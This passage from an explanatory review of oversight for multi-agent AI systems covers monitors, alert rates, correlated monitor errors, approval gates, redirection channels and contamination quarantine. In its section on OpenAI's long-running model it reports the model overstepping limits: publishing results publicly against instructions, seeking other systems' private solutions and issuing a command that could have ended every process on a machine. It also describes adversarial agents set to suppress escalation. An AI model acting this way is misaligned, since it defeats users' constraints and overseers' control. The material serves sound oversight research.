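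An alert may also fail to identify the component responsible. In the purchasing system, the operator would then know that something had gone wrong but not which of the four components to pause. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors detect misbehaviour, but not whether they can identify the step responsible. It also found that monitors with extra training on examples of misbehaviour generalised poorly.

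### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a move from checking single actions to checking trajectories. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work unattended for very long periods and had begun limited internal use. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

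In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but it also published them in a public code repository. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. Each step in such a sequence could look acceptable on its own, yet together the steps could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

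Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Once paused, the model cannot continue until the user responds.

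To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI does not give the number of replays, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The replays came from known incidents, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of failure, and OpenAI notes that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. The lack of reported circumvention depends partly on the same monitoring that is being assessed, which could have missed cases. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and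 it did no damage only because it happened to time out.

The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In a modular system, pausing one session might not be enough, because the payment agent could still pay the fraudster while the maintenance manager was reading the research agent's log.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

A monitor also needs a rule for deciding which cases deserve more attention. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models its rule on a hospital, where a nurse may refer a case to a physician and a physician may refer it to a specialist. The system assesses medical requests and cases for risk. One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case requires, and another assigns the recruited experts to tiers.

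Tier 1 uses up to three agents to screen for obvious risks, Tier 2 uses up to two for specialised review, and Tier 3 uses one for complex or critical cases. Each agent returns a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation.

A case becomes a candidate for the next tier if

(at least one agent in the tier raises its flag) or (the tier's consensus is to escalate).

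The higher tier can then accept the case or send it back with feedback. In the experiments, Tier 2 accepted 85 per cent of the cases referred to it, and Tier 3 accepted 70 per cent. The system fixes its team of experts at the start, so an agent cannot call in a pharmacist if it discovers halfway through that the case needs one. At the end, a separate agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the final assessment. The system may also ask for a human clinician.

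Kim and colleagues compared this design with single models and with other groups of agents on five benchmarks. The table gives their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tiered Agentic Oversight | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts, % | 64.6 ± 3.8 | 60.6 ± 2.6 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health, % correct | 92.0 ± 2.1 | 91.3 ± 1.8 |
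| Medical Triage | Choices that match a specified ethical principle, % | 62.0 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to manipulative pairs of text and image, % | 90.3 ± 1.2 | 89.2 ± 1.9 |
| MedSafetyBench | Response to unethical medical requests, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.85 ± 0.02 | 4.81 ± 0.08 |

The leads on SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench are smaller than the reported spread, and the paper includes no significance tests. The largest gain, 8.2 percentage points, was on red teaming with a smaller Gemini model. The MedSafetyBench results are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues define the score as harmfulness, with lower values safer, but their tables treat higher values as better. They may have reversed the scale, as they explicitly did for MM-SafetyBench.

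That matters for the ablations, in which the researchers removed or rearranged parts of the system, because several used MedSafetyBench. The safety score fell most when they removed the Tier 1 agents, less when they removed Tier 2, and least when they removed Tier 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that Tier 1 is crucial. But they removed three agents from Tier 1 and only one from Tier 3, so the number of agents may explain part of the difference.

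Other comparisons support their conclusion better. The full system scored over 3.2 per cent higher than versions that gave every agent the same tier's role, and the version with only Tier 3 roles did worst. Giving the strongest models to the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. This makes sense, because the first tier decides whether any other tier sees the case. Letting agents discuss cases within and between tiers raised the score from 4.81 to 4.93. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that the lower tiers absorbed up to 24 per cent of individual agents' errors.

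Kim and colleagues also added hostile agents instructed to understate risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as their share grew, though less than in two other multi-agent systems. The escalation rule offers some protection because one honest agent can raise a flag even if the others object, but hostile agents can still outnumber honest ones in the discussion that follows.

The system often requested human review when its agents were confident. Median confidence was higher in cases where it requested review than in cases where it did not, and it rated most cases with confidence above 0.90 as high or critical risk. This pattern, which Kim and colleagues call counterintuitive, makes sense because the score measures confidence in the risk assessment. An agent that is 95 per cent sure that a prescription is dangerous has a good reason to call a doctor. A rule that sends only uncertain cases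 to people would therefore miss many of the cases that matter most. An agent that is confident but wrong in rating a risk as low is more worrying, because it does not request review.

In the clinician study, six doctors (the paper gives five at one point) worked through 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision first and then reviewed the system's reasoning and recommendation. The system alone was right in 8 cases. The doctors' feedback raised this to 12 by correcting four wrong answers, and it made no right answers wrong. If feedback were equally likely to help or harm, all four changes would be improvements one time in sixteen, so the result is only suggestive.

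The doctors themselves scored 51.8 per cent on average, which may partly reflect the benchmark, where the right answer is the one that matches a given ethical principle. They agreed moderately on whether human review was necessary (intraclass correlation 0.61, where 1 is complete agreement). They agreed less on how appropriate the output was (0.26), and not at all in their confidence that the system had identified the main risks (−0.10). Because the doctors reviewed all 20 cases, the study measures the value of their feedback but not whether the system requests it at the right moments.

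All of these tests use written cases, so the tiers never have to follow a running agent's trajectory. Kim and colleagues list the oversight of multi-step diagnosis and treatment planning as future work. *HAMAgent*, a survey of multi-agent systems in digital health, argues that such automated oversight cannot fully replace people, because the agents' reasoning is still partly uncontrollable and difficult to explain.

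### What an alert is worth

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If a system's components perform 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of harmful actions will flag 9. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless actions, it will produce about 100 false alerts, and only about 8 per cent of the day's alerts will be for harmful actions.

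In general, the share of real alerts is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. To make half of the alerts real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent. The share also falls as the system becomes safer. With one harmful action a day instead of ten, more than 99 per cent of alerts would be false, although the monitor had not changed.

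With these numbers, pausing a component on every alert would stop the system about 100 times a day for no reason. If every alert went to a person instead, the nine that matter would soon get lost in the queue. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* calls high false-alarm rates impractical because the alerts would overwhelm the more expensive oversight behind the monitor. A designer can send weak alerts to a log or a second monitor and let only strong ones pause a component.

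The number of false alarms also depends on whether a monitor scores individual actions or whole tasks. Suppose the 10,000 actions belong to 500 tasks of 20 actions each. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per action, and if false alarms are independent, about 18 per cent of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. A trajectory monitor that scores each task once, with the same error rate, would wrongly flag only about 5 of the 500 tasks. However, it might not achieve that rate on longer, more complicated material, and a single score at the end would come too late to prevent any harm. Inspecting the task while it runs could catch problems earlier, but each extra inspection adds another chance of a false alarm.

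### Monitors that miss the same cases

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious way to catch more. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss 10 per cent together. Between these extremes, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

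where p is the miss rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the two monitors jointly miss 5.5 per cent.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines their alerts. The next table continues the example of 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed per day | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
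| One monitor | 1 | 100 |
| Two independent monitors, alert if either one objects | 0.1 | 199 |
| Two independent monitors, alert only if both object | 1.9 | 1 |
| Two monitors that make identical errors | 1 | 100 |

Tiered Agentic Oversight uses the "either" rule within a tier, so one agent's flag is enough to send a case to the next tier, which can then reject it. This can catch more harm without sending every false alarm further up, but only if the agents fail on different cases.

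The evidence suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The most accurate models are the natural candidates for monitors, but they may miss another accurate model's errors because they tend to make the same ones.

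Buying the second monitor from another developer may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data did not lower it. The 0.77 figure describes forecasting errors rather than missed alarms, so it should not be used in the formula above.

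*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by small models. Across four sets of questions, error correlations were 0.73 to 0.91 between single answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. A different model was therefore a better check than another copy of the same model. Unlike the 2025 work, the paper found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. Letting the models debate improved on a single model by only 2 to 8 per cent.

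Models make errors on the same cases partly because some cases are difficult for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models judge their teammates. Shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently. Copies of some models had more errors in common than shared difficulty predicted. Using different models removed this additional overlap but not the effect of difficulty.

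None of these experiments measures how often a monitor misses an error made by a component built on the same model. Designers need that figure, which could be better or worse than these results suggest. A monitor has a different prompt and may see evidence that the component lacks, but an e-mail that deceives one copy of a model may deceive another. Kim and colleagues used agents that shared an underlying model in their main experiments, and they warn that such agents may make correlated errors. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists the same risk, along with superficial consensus, for systems in which several agents play specialists.

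An organisation can measure how much its own monitors' misses overlap by planting harmful actions in a test system and recording which monitors miss each one. It needs these joint results because each monitor's separate miss rate doesn't show the overlap. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of 200 planted actions, about 2 actions would get past both if their misses were almost independent, and about 20 if their misses were nearly identical.

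Different models can still fail together if they rely on the same information. In the purchasing fraud, all the monitors would approve the payment if they all read the falsified ledger, no matter how many there were. The telephone check is a better second monitor if the number comes from an old contract and not from the e-mail or anything copied from it.

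## Where should people be able to intervene, and how can they redirect a component?

A telephone check can stop the fraudulent payment only if the workflow waits while someone makes the call. Each wait takes up a person's time and delays the purchase, so a company has to decide where waits are most useful. It also has to decide what a person can do at those points besides approve or reject, because giving new instructions to a component that is working on the wrong task is more useful than rejecting its work.

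### Before the action, after it, or on a signal

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes three common points for human intervention. With approval before the action, the agent pauses until a person confirms. With review after the action, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues. With escalation, the agent runs by itself until a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, halts it and brings in a person.

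Guidance for organisations commonly bases the choice on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Risk combines the chance of an error with the harm it would do. Reversibility determines whether a later review can help. Someone who reads the ledger every evening can correct a wrong entry but cannot recall a settled transfer. Sensitivity covers harm that is hard to express in money, such as disclosing employees' personal data. In the purchasing system, transfers would therefore need prior approval, ordinary ledger entries could go to a daily review, and requests for quotes could run unattended unless a monitor raises an alert.

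*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar criteria to sort actions into three tiers. Reading and calculating need no approval. Recoverable actions go ahead, but the user gets a notification and can undo them. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as sending money or deleting data, wait for approval. The guide puts sending e-mail in the middle tier, which is questionable, because nobody can undo an e-mail once the recipient has read it. An undo button works only if the mail server holds each message for a few minutes before sending it, and even then the message goes out if nobody is watching.

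Many builders seem to leave such points out. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows from n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, and found that most connect a model's output to an action without an explicit human step. In one case, which resembles the purchasing system, staff upload invoices through Slack, a model extracts the supplier and the amount due, and ordinary code looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. The workflow sends ambiguous invoices to a person and waits for the answer. This arrangement would catch a duplicate invoice but would probably miss the purchasing fraud, because the false account number is already in the database and nothing about the invoice looks ambiguous.

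### Finding the points that every path crosses

A designer can find the necessary gates by drawing the system as a graph. Each component, file and tool is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can influence the second. The graph ends at the effects the company cannot undo. The designer then looks for the smallest set of points that every path to those effects must pass through, called a minimum cut.

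| Irreversible effect | Ways to reach it | Point that all of them cross |
|---|---|---|
| Settled transfer | The payment agent pays an invoice, or a scheduled transfer falls due | Bank gateway |
| Collection under a new direct debit | The planner or the records agent files a mandate | Mandate form |
| Delivered e-mail | The research agent or a subagent asks for a quote, or the planner sends an order | Outgoing mail server |

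The smallest set here has three points, because the three effects have routes that share no point, so each route needs its own gate. Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, states that the smallest number of points that break every path equals the largest number of paths that share no point. A designer who has found three separate routes, and three gates that together block every route, can therefore stop looking for a smaller set.

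People need a way to intervene at every component, because an error can begin in any of them. The planner starts every purchase, but a gate there isn't enough, since the payment agent can misread an invoice long after the maintenance manager has approved a sensible plan.

Some points on a path cannot serve as gates. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that blocks tool calls when an agent may have picked up hostile instructions. The software gives each possible break in a path a weight, which is infinite if the software cannot make the break, as with any action that is already complete. It then chooses the set of breaks with the lowest total weight. It makes this decision immediately before the tool runs, because it then has the exact action, the user's original request and the record of what the agent has read, and can still stop the action. A company choosing gates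 for human reviewers could weight each point by the number of reviews it would cause, and exclude points that the company does not control, such as settlement at the bank.

A minimum cut gives a person the chance to review every irreversible effect, but that person may lack the information to judge it. At the bank gateway, the finance officer sees a transfer that matches the ledger. Someone reviewing the change of bank details sees the old number, the new number and the e-mail that prompted it. The company should therefore also put a gate at the change of bank details, even though the minimum cut does not require one.

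*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for workflow paths that bypass human review. It extracts the workflow graph from any of four common agent frameworks, removes every human step, and searches forward from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, the workflow can use that tool without human review. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A simpler version of the check only tests whether the workflow contains a human step, so a workflow could pass even if that step is on the wrong branch.

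Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they had built themselves, and 55 per cent violated a rule requiring a human gate. They designed the set to exercise the program, so this figure does not show how common the fault is in practice. For one framework, the program identifies human steps partly by their names, so a mislabelled step could pass as a gate. The program also has to run again whenever the graph changes, for instance when the research agent starts a subagent.

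A gate on the graph also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action it controls must pass through it. In the main example of *Guarded Commits* (2026), an agent writes a code change and asks a person to approve merging it, but the agent could merge the change itself if it held the merge credential.

Designers also have to define what an approval covers. According to *Guarded Commits*, the code-hosting service GitHub can tie an approval to one version of a change, but not to a fixed copy of the evidence the reviewer saw or to the version of the policy in force. In purchasing, if the finance officer approves a transfer at 10:00 and the records agent changes the supplier's account number at 10:05, the approval should lapse. The gate has to store the amount, the account number and the supporting documents with the approval, and check just before the transfer that none of them has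 changed.

### What one review is worth

The graph shows where a gate is possible, but a gate at every effect would stop each e-mail and each small payment. An approximate calculation can separate the gates worth having from the rest. An action deserves a gate if

pcL > r + d

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error, r is the cost of the reviewer's time and d is the cost of the delay. The figures below are illustrative.

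| Action | Chance of error | Share caught | Loss | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.5% | 70% | €20,000 | €70 |
| Ordinary record edit | 2% | 70% | €50 | €0.70 |
| Change of bank details | 2% | 70% | €20,000 | €280 |

Suppose a review takes five minutes of the finance officer's time, at €60 an hour, and the delay costs another €2. Each review then costs €7. Reviewing a payment is worth €70, or ten times the cost, but reviewing an ordinary edit is worth only €0.70. An edit would justify a review only if the time and delay together cost less than that, and €0.70 covers just 42 seconds of the officer's time even if the delay costs nothing.

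The last row matters because a change of bank details is also a record edit, so a company that calculates one average for all edits would leave that change without a gate. Companies need to sort actions by what depends on them, which a tool's name doesn't reliably show.

The same calculation works for the other two placements. For a review after the action, L is the part of the loss the company can still recover. If it can recover only a tenth of a misdirected payment the next day, reviewing it then is worth €7, which barely covers the cost of the review.

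The result of escalation depends on the monitor. If 5 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of wrong payments and 1 per cent of correct ones, the officer would review about 14 payments instead of 1,000. He would catch 3.15 errors on average, compared with 3.5 if he reviewed everything. After subtracting the cost of the reviews, each arrangement saves about €63,000. Escalation looks much better if the officer has other work to do. However, the calculation assumes that the monitor misses one error in ten, whatever the cause of the error. A monitor that relies on the falsified ledger would miss the fraud every time, so new account numbers should go to a person whether or not the monitor flags them.

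The formula leaves out the correct actions that reviewers reject. If the officer refuses 1 per cent of correct payments and each refusal costs €100 to sort out, these refusals cost about €1 per payment on average. This makes little difference at €70 but could change the result in a closer case.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests two ways to limit the work and delay that gates add. One is to batch requests, so that a person sees five file changes together instead of answering five prompts. This saves time, but the reviewer may catch fewer errors if they skim the list. The other is to decide in advance whether the system should send a reminder, take a safe default or abandon the task when nobody answers. For a payment, the safe default is to wait, which may incur a late fee.

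### When the estimates are poor

Few companies know these numbers well, but rough estimates are often enough to decide whether to add a gate. At €7 per review, the payment gate breaks even at an error rate of 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. A gate on ordinary edits would break even only at an error rate of 20 per cent, ten times the estimate. The company needs precise estimates only for actions between these extremes.

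Rare errors are hard to measure. If the payment agent has made no mistakes in 200 payments, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. The company would need roughly 6,000 payments without an error to show that the rate is below the break-even point.

Losses are even harder to estimate, because a few very large ones can dominate the average. Suppose that 99 errors out of 100 cost €1,000 each and one costs €1.9 million. The average is about €20,000, but a company that has seen only 20 errors has an 82 per cent chance of having seen no expensive ones. In that case it would put the average loss at €1,000, value each review at €3.50, and remove the gate. It is therefore safer to base L on the worst plausible payment than on past losses, or to set a limit above which every payment needs approval.

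Past approvals can also mislead. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests considering automatic approval for a type of action that users always approve. In the payment example, an officer who catches 70 per cent of errors approves 99.65 per cent of payments, yet each review is worth €70. Such a high approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable, that mistakes are rare and expensive, or that the reviewer has stopped reading. A company can distinguish these cases by checking a random sample of approved payments more thoroughly.

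The formula also assumes that errors are accidental. A fraudster who learns that payments under €500 need no approval will send invoices for €490, so the rule itself will raise the error rate in that group. The minimum cut is a better guide against deliberate attacks because it covers every route, regardless of how likely anyone is to use it. Small payments therefore also need some control at the bank gateway, such as a daily limit.

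### Redirecting through the plan

At a gate, the maintenance manager may find that the payment is correct but the plan behind it is wrong. She might want an extra step that confirms the supplier's delivery date, or a different agent to compare the quotes. Rejecting the payment would not change the plan.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a prototype called AMBIPOM that shows the plan as a graph and lets people edit it. Each box is a subtask with an assigned agent, inputs and outputs, and an arrow shows that one subtask uses another's result. A person can run a single box and inspect its output before running the rest. He and colleagues classify the possible edits in three ways:

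- **Mode.** A semantic edit is an instruction in ordinary language, which a language model interprets. A structural edit changes the graph directly.
- **Scope.** A global edit applies to the whole plan, and a targeted edit applies to selected boxes.
- **Level.** A low-level edit adds, changes or deletes one item. A high-level edit combines several such changes, for example to merge two boxes or split one.

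For a targeted instruction, the model rewrites only the selected part S of the plan P, and the software joins the result to the remainder:

P′ = planner(S, instruction) ⊕ (P \ S)

A replacement component must accept the same kinds of input and produce the same kinds of output as the old one. If the manager selects the supplier search and writes "only suppliers we have used before", the ordering and payment steps don't change.

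Thirteen employees of an industrial research lab each corrected four faulty plans with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version that offered only global instructions and low-level edits. Final answers were correct slightly more often with the simpler version (71 per cent, against 63 per cent with AMBIPOM), contrary to what He and colleagues expected. The difference is four answers out of 52, so it may well be chance. Participants reported less mental effort for structural edits in AMBIPOM (3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4), but made more changes per task with it (45, against 30).

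Participants also checked less carefully as the sessions went on, examining intermediate results early on but later accepting outputs that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, much less than a working day. In the review formula, c falls as the reviewer gets tired, so adding gates can reduce the value of a company's existing gates.

A second experiment tested how well language models carry out requested changes. He and colleagues damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, then gave a model an instruction for repairing each. They also ran the repaired plans for a subset of arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of these plans that produced the right answer, counting only repairs that fitted back into the plan.

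| Repair needed | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model rewrites the selected part | Same, but the model can read the whole plan | Model writes a list of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Assign another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |

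Targeted instructions worked well for changes inside a step and very badly for some changes to the plan's structure. The model is usually given only the selected part, so it has little information about how a new step should connect to the others. Wording may also explain part of the gap between targeted and global instructions, because the global ones named the affected steps by number while the targeted ones referred only to the selection.

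Rewriting the whole plan sometimes altered steps that nobody had asked to change, up to 2.7 per cent of them for one type of repair, while targeted instructions never did. After a global rewrite, a person should therefore compare every step of the new plan with the old one, including those that were already correct.

Unfortunately, the purchasing fraud calls for adding a step, because the plan lacks a telephone check. The results suggest that the manager should either add that box to the graph by hand or ask for a new plan and read all of it. These results come from artificial faults and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may do better. AMBIPOM also edits only the plan, not permissions. If the payment agent has already started its subtask, changing the box in the graph may not stop it.

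### Instructions that last

In most systems, people can redirect a running agent only by typing into a message box. The instruction is added to the other text in the model's context, and its effect can vary.

The model may misunderstand an instruction. "Go easy on Hansen" could mean fewer orders from that supplier, smaller ones, or politer e-mails. The instruction may also disappear because the context has a size limit. Zhou and colleagues describe how harnesses summarise older exchanges and drop material that seems less relevant to the current subtask. For example, "Never order from Hansen without asking me" might survive in a summary only as "user has concerns about Hansen".

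Later text can outweigh an instruction that is still in the model's context. After the research agent has read forty web pages and a dozen e-mails from suppliers, one sentence from the manager is a very small part of that context. OpenAI's long-running model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it published them elsewhere. An instruction may also fail to reach the lower levels of the hierarchy. If the manager gives it to the planner, subagents that already have their tasks will not receive it.

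*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate channel for human directives to the orchestrator. The operator fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the robot or task concerned, the urgency and the duration. A server rejects incomplete or invalid entries, so the operator has to correct them before anything reaches the orchestrator. The server stores valid directives in a list and places the whole list at the start of every prompt the orchestrator receives. Only the operator's interface has the credential to change the list, so the orchestrator can read directives but cannot add or delete them.

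There are three types of directive. The purchasing examples here are additions, because Tran and colleagues worked with robots.

| Type | Purpose | Possible use in purchasing | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | States a limit the orchestrator doesn't know about | Place no orders with this supplier | When the operator lifts it, or the job is complete |
| Priority | Raises the urgency of a task or type of task | Buy the pump seals first | When the operator cancels it, or the task is complete |
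| Strategy | Sets a general approach for a time | Ask at least three suppliers for quotes on the next five orders | After a set number of planning rounds, or at the end of the mission |

If directives conflict, constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. Within a type, a newer directive replaces an older one about the same robot or task. Ordinary code applies these rules when it assembles the prompt. Tran and colleagues write in one place that constraints last until the operator lifts them, but their algorithm also deletes a constraint once the job it concerns is complete. A ban on a suspicious supplier, for example, should stay in force after a single order is complete.

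The researchers tested the method with nine language models that assigned tasks to simulated robots. Each of the eight scenarios contained a particular difficulty, such as an urgent task in a sealed room that no robot could reach. They ran every combination of model and scenario five times, with and without a suitable directive. Tallying their results gives 18 combinations in which the directive improved the success rate, 13 in which it lowered the rate and 40 in which it made no difference. They excluded one more, in which DeepSeek-R1 reached its output limit before assigning any tasks.

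The method worked best in the sealed-room scenario, where four models that failed every time without the directive completed at least half of the work with it, and no model did worse. But in the scenario where several robots had to move each piece of cargo together, one model went from complete success to complete failure. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted which would benefit. Most of the nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so a company would have to test the model it uses.

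These experiments also leave the main claim untested. The models in the comparison runs received no directive, so the results cannot show that a form and a fixed position work better than the same words in an ordinary message. The argument that plain instructions fade rests on earlier research into how models use long contexts. The operator gave each directive before the first round of planning, so nobody redirected an orchestrator in the middle of its work.

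The separate channel keeps the harness from summarising the directive away and lets the operator look up which directives are in force. But a directive still reaches the model as text, and the model may not follow it. Tran and colleagues call some constraints "hard", but the channel itself does not prevent the orchestrator from breaking them. If the company must not pay a certain supplier, it should enter that constraint so the planner looks for an alternative, and also remove the supplier from the payment agent's permissions so a planner mistake cannot cause a payment.

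### Halting compared with redirecting

The choice between halting a component and redirecting it depends mainly on whether its context is still worth keeping.

| | Halt, then start a new run | Redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Lost, including any false information in it | Kept, including any false information in it |
| Finished work | Survives only if the harness has stored it elsewhere | Remains available to the component |
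| Permissions | Assigned again for the new run | Unchanged unless someone revokes them |
| What success depends on | Ordinary software that ends the run | A model that understands and follows the new instruction |

If the manager needs sixty seals instead of forty, redirecting the research agent makes sense because it has already found suppliers and read their terms, and only the quantity has changed. If the agent has accepted a fraudster's e-mail as genuine, it is safer to start a new run without the e-mail. Redirecting the agent would leave the e-mail in its context, where it can influence later steps even after someone has told the agent to disregard it.

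Redirecting is also a poor choice if the component is ignoring instructions, since it depends on the component following them, and it is too slow to stop an action that is about to happen. Pausing the component first gives the operator time to read its recent steps and decide what to do, provided the pause does not leave the ledger half updated.

The main drawback of halting is losing finished work, and good storage reduces that loss. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system of agents that helps economists develop theories, saves the output of each stage in a shared workspace. When one of its quality gates finds a problem, the system pauses and reports the reason, the severity and the stage it recommends returning to. The researcher can accept that recommendation, edit the output, end the run or, where the gate permits it, override the gate with a written justification. The system always stops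 at one point, even if it has found no problem, because the researcher has to choose which concept of economic equilibrium the model will use.

Going back one stage combines some advantages of both acts. In the purchasing system, the harness could save each quote as a separate file with its source. After the fraud, the operator could end the research agent's run, delete the fraudulent quote, and give a new agent the other eleven. The new agent would not have to contact those suppliers again, and its context would not contain the false account number. The operator would still have to correct the supplier database.

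## How can one faulty component be isolated while the rest keeps working?

In the purchasing fraud, stopping only the research agent would be too late, because other components have already used the false account number. Stopping all four components would prevent the payment but also interrupt every unrelated purchase. To block the payment without interrupting other purchases, the operator needs to know which components have used the false number and what they could still do with it.

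The false number spreads between agents that never delegated to each other, so the authority tree does not show where it went. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock, a controller that runs on top of EdgeCitadel, to trace a fault across the tree's branches and block only the actions the fault has reached.

### Tracing the contamination

Airlock keeps a provenance graph, a record of which component used whose output. EdgeCitadel's coordinator builds it from the daemons' journals. Each arrow runs from a source to something it may have influenced. Some arrows show that a component read a file or a message. Others link successive turns of a conversation, because a model carries earlier text into later turns. Arrows also record delegation, but contamination does not spread along them.

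An alert names one or more faulty outputs, which form the set X₀. Airlock marks a file or a component's run, v, as tainted under this rule:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or v used some tainted u at or after the time u became tainted

Whether the error affects a payment run depends on when the run read the database. If the records agent entered the false account number at 10:00, the error affects a run that read the database at 10:10 but not one that read it at 9:50.

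Unless a component declares which inputs it used, the daemon treats every input the component received as used. If a planner receives twelve quotes and one is false, the daemon therefore treats the planner as tainted, even if the planner ignored the false quote.

Airlock defaults to full quarantine. It pauses every tainted run, withdraws the run's ability to cause external effects, and holds all tainted files and pending actions. This needs no further calculation, but it can stop a lot of sound work. If the payment agent is handling ten invoices in one run and one of them carries the false number, all ten must wait.

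### Working out the smallest cut

Airlock's other response, the optimised cut, blocks only the routes from tainted work to protected effects, which are the effects an operator has said tainted work must never cause. The coordinator draws a graph of current work and adds the next step each component could take. It then looks for the set of switches with the lowest total weight that would close every route. The same minimum-cut method is used to place approval gates, but here the switches take time to work and the components keep acting in the meantime.

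Suppose the real supplier calls to say it has not changed banks, and the operator flags the false quote. The records agent, the payment agent and the planner have all used the quote. Within ten seconds, the payment agent could submit a transfer to the false account and the planner could email the order to the fraudster. An earlier payment run has also scheduled a deposit that will go out in two seconds. The invented figures below represent the unrelated work that each switch would interrupt.

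| Switch | What it blocks | Cost | In force after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the payment agent | New transfer | 10 | 1 second |
| Withdraw its permission to pay this supplier | New transfer | 1 | 1 second |
| Hold the scheduled deposit | Deposit | 1 | 3 seconds |
| Refuse all payments to this supplier at the bank gateway | New transfer and deposit | 3 | 1 second |
| Pause the planner | Order e-mail | 15 | 1 second |
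| Hold the order e-mail | Order e-mail | 1 | 1 second |

The lowest-cost solution that works is to refuse payments at the gateway and hold the e-mail, at a total cost of 4. Withdrawing the permission and holding both the deposit and the e-mail would cost only 3, but the deposit will have gone out a second before its hold takes effect. The records agent needs no switch of its own, because it can reach the bank only through the payment agent. Full quarantine would cost at least 25, since it pauses both the payment agent and the planner, and its hold on the deposit would also come too late.

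Airlock counts a switch as blocking an effect only if

now + β + L < d

where β is an allowance for planning, L is the expected time for the switch to take effect, and d is the earliest time at which the effect could happen. The defaults are 50 milliseconds for β and 400 for L. These are only estimates. In the main tests, one command in a hundred to the busiest host took 2.3 seconds or more.

Finding the optimal set of switches can be extremely slow in the worst case, because a single switch may close routes in several parts of the graph. Zhan and colleagues prove that the problem becomes easy if each switch acts at a single point and the switches at each point are nested or separate. Pausing a run and withdrawing one of its permissions are nested, for example, because the pause blocks everything the withdrawal would block. Airlock checks for this condition, and when it holds, the calculation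 takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

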